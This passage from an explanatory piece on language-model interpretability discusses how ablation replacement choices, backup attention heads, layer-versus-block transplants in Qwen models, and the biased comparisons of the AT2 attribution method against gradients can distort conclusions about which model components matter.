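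The choice of replacement also matters in milder cases. Li and colleagues repeated their test with eight ways of replacing the heads' outputs. With the least favourable replacement, the share of the shift that disappeared fell to 0.52 for the strings with all the C's first and to 0.71 for random strings.

Backup components cause the opposite error by making an important part look unimportant. Removing several parts together can expose a backup, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Pythia-410M's 384 heads form 73,536 pairs, and a backup may involve more than two heads. Transplants avoid this problem because nothing is removed, but they need pairs of prompts that match in length and position and differ only in the fact under study. Such pairs are easy to write for lists like "mango=wood" and much harder to write for a legal document.

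Results also depend on how much of the model is transplanted. In the two Qwen models where Zeng and colleagues compared whole blocks with single layers, transplanting the three-layer block redirected nearly every answer, while transplanting any one of its layers alone redirected none. Someone who tested only single layers would have concluded that none of them directed the lookup.

Finally, a test can favour one of the methods it compares. AT2 is trained to predict the effects of random removals, and both measures in the test use removals, so it has an advantage over gradients, which are computed without them. The gradient method in that comparison also ignored the sign of each gradient, so a word that made the response less likely could get a high score. Multiplying the gradient by the input or the attention weight can reduce this error. The comparison with repeated removal is fairer because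 that method also learns from removals. A stricter test of AT2 would learn the coefficients by hiding tokens and then check them against a different change, such as replacing a fact in the text with a false one and seeing whether the answer changes to match.
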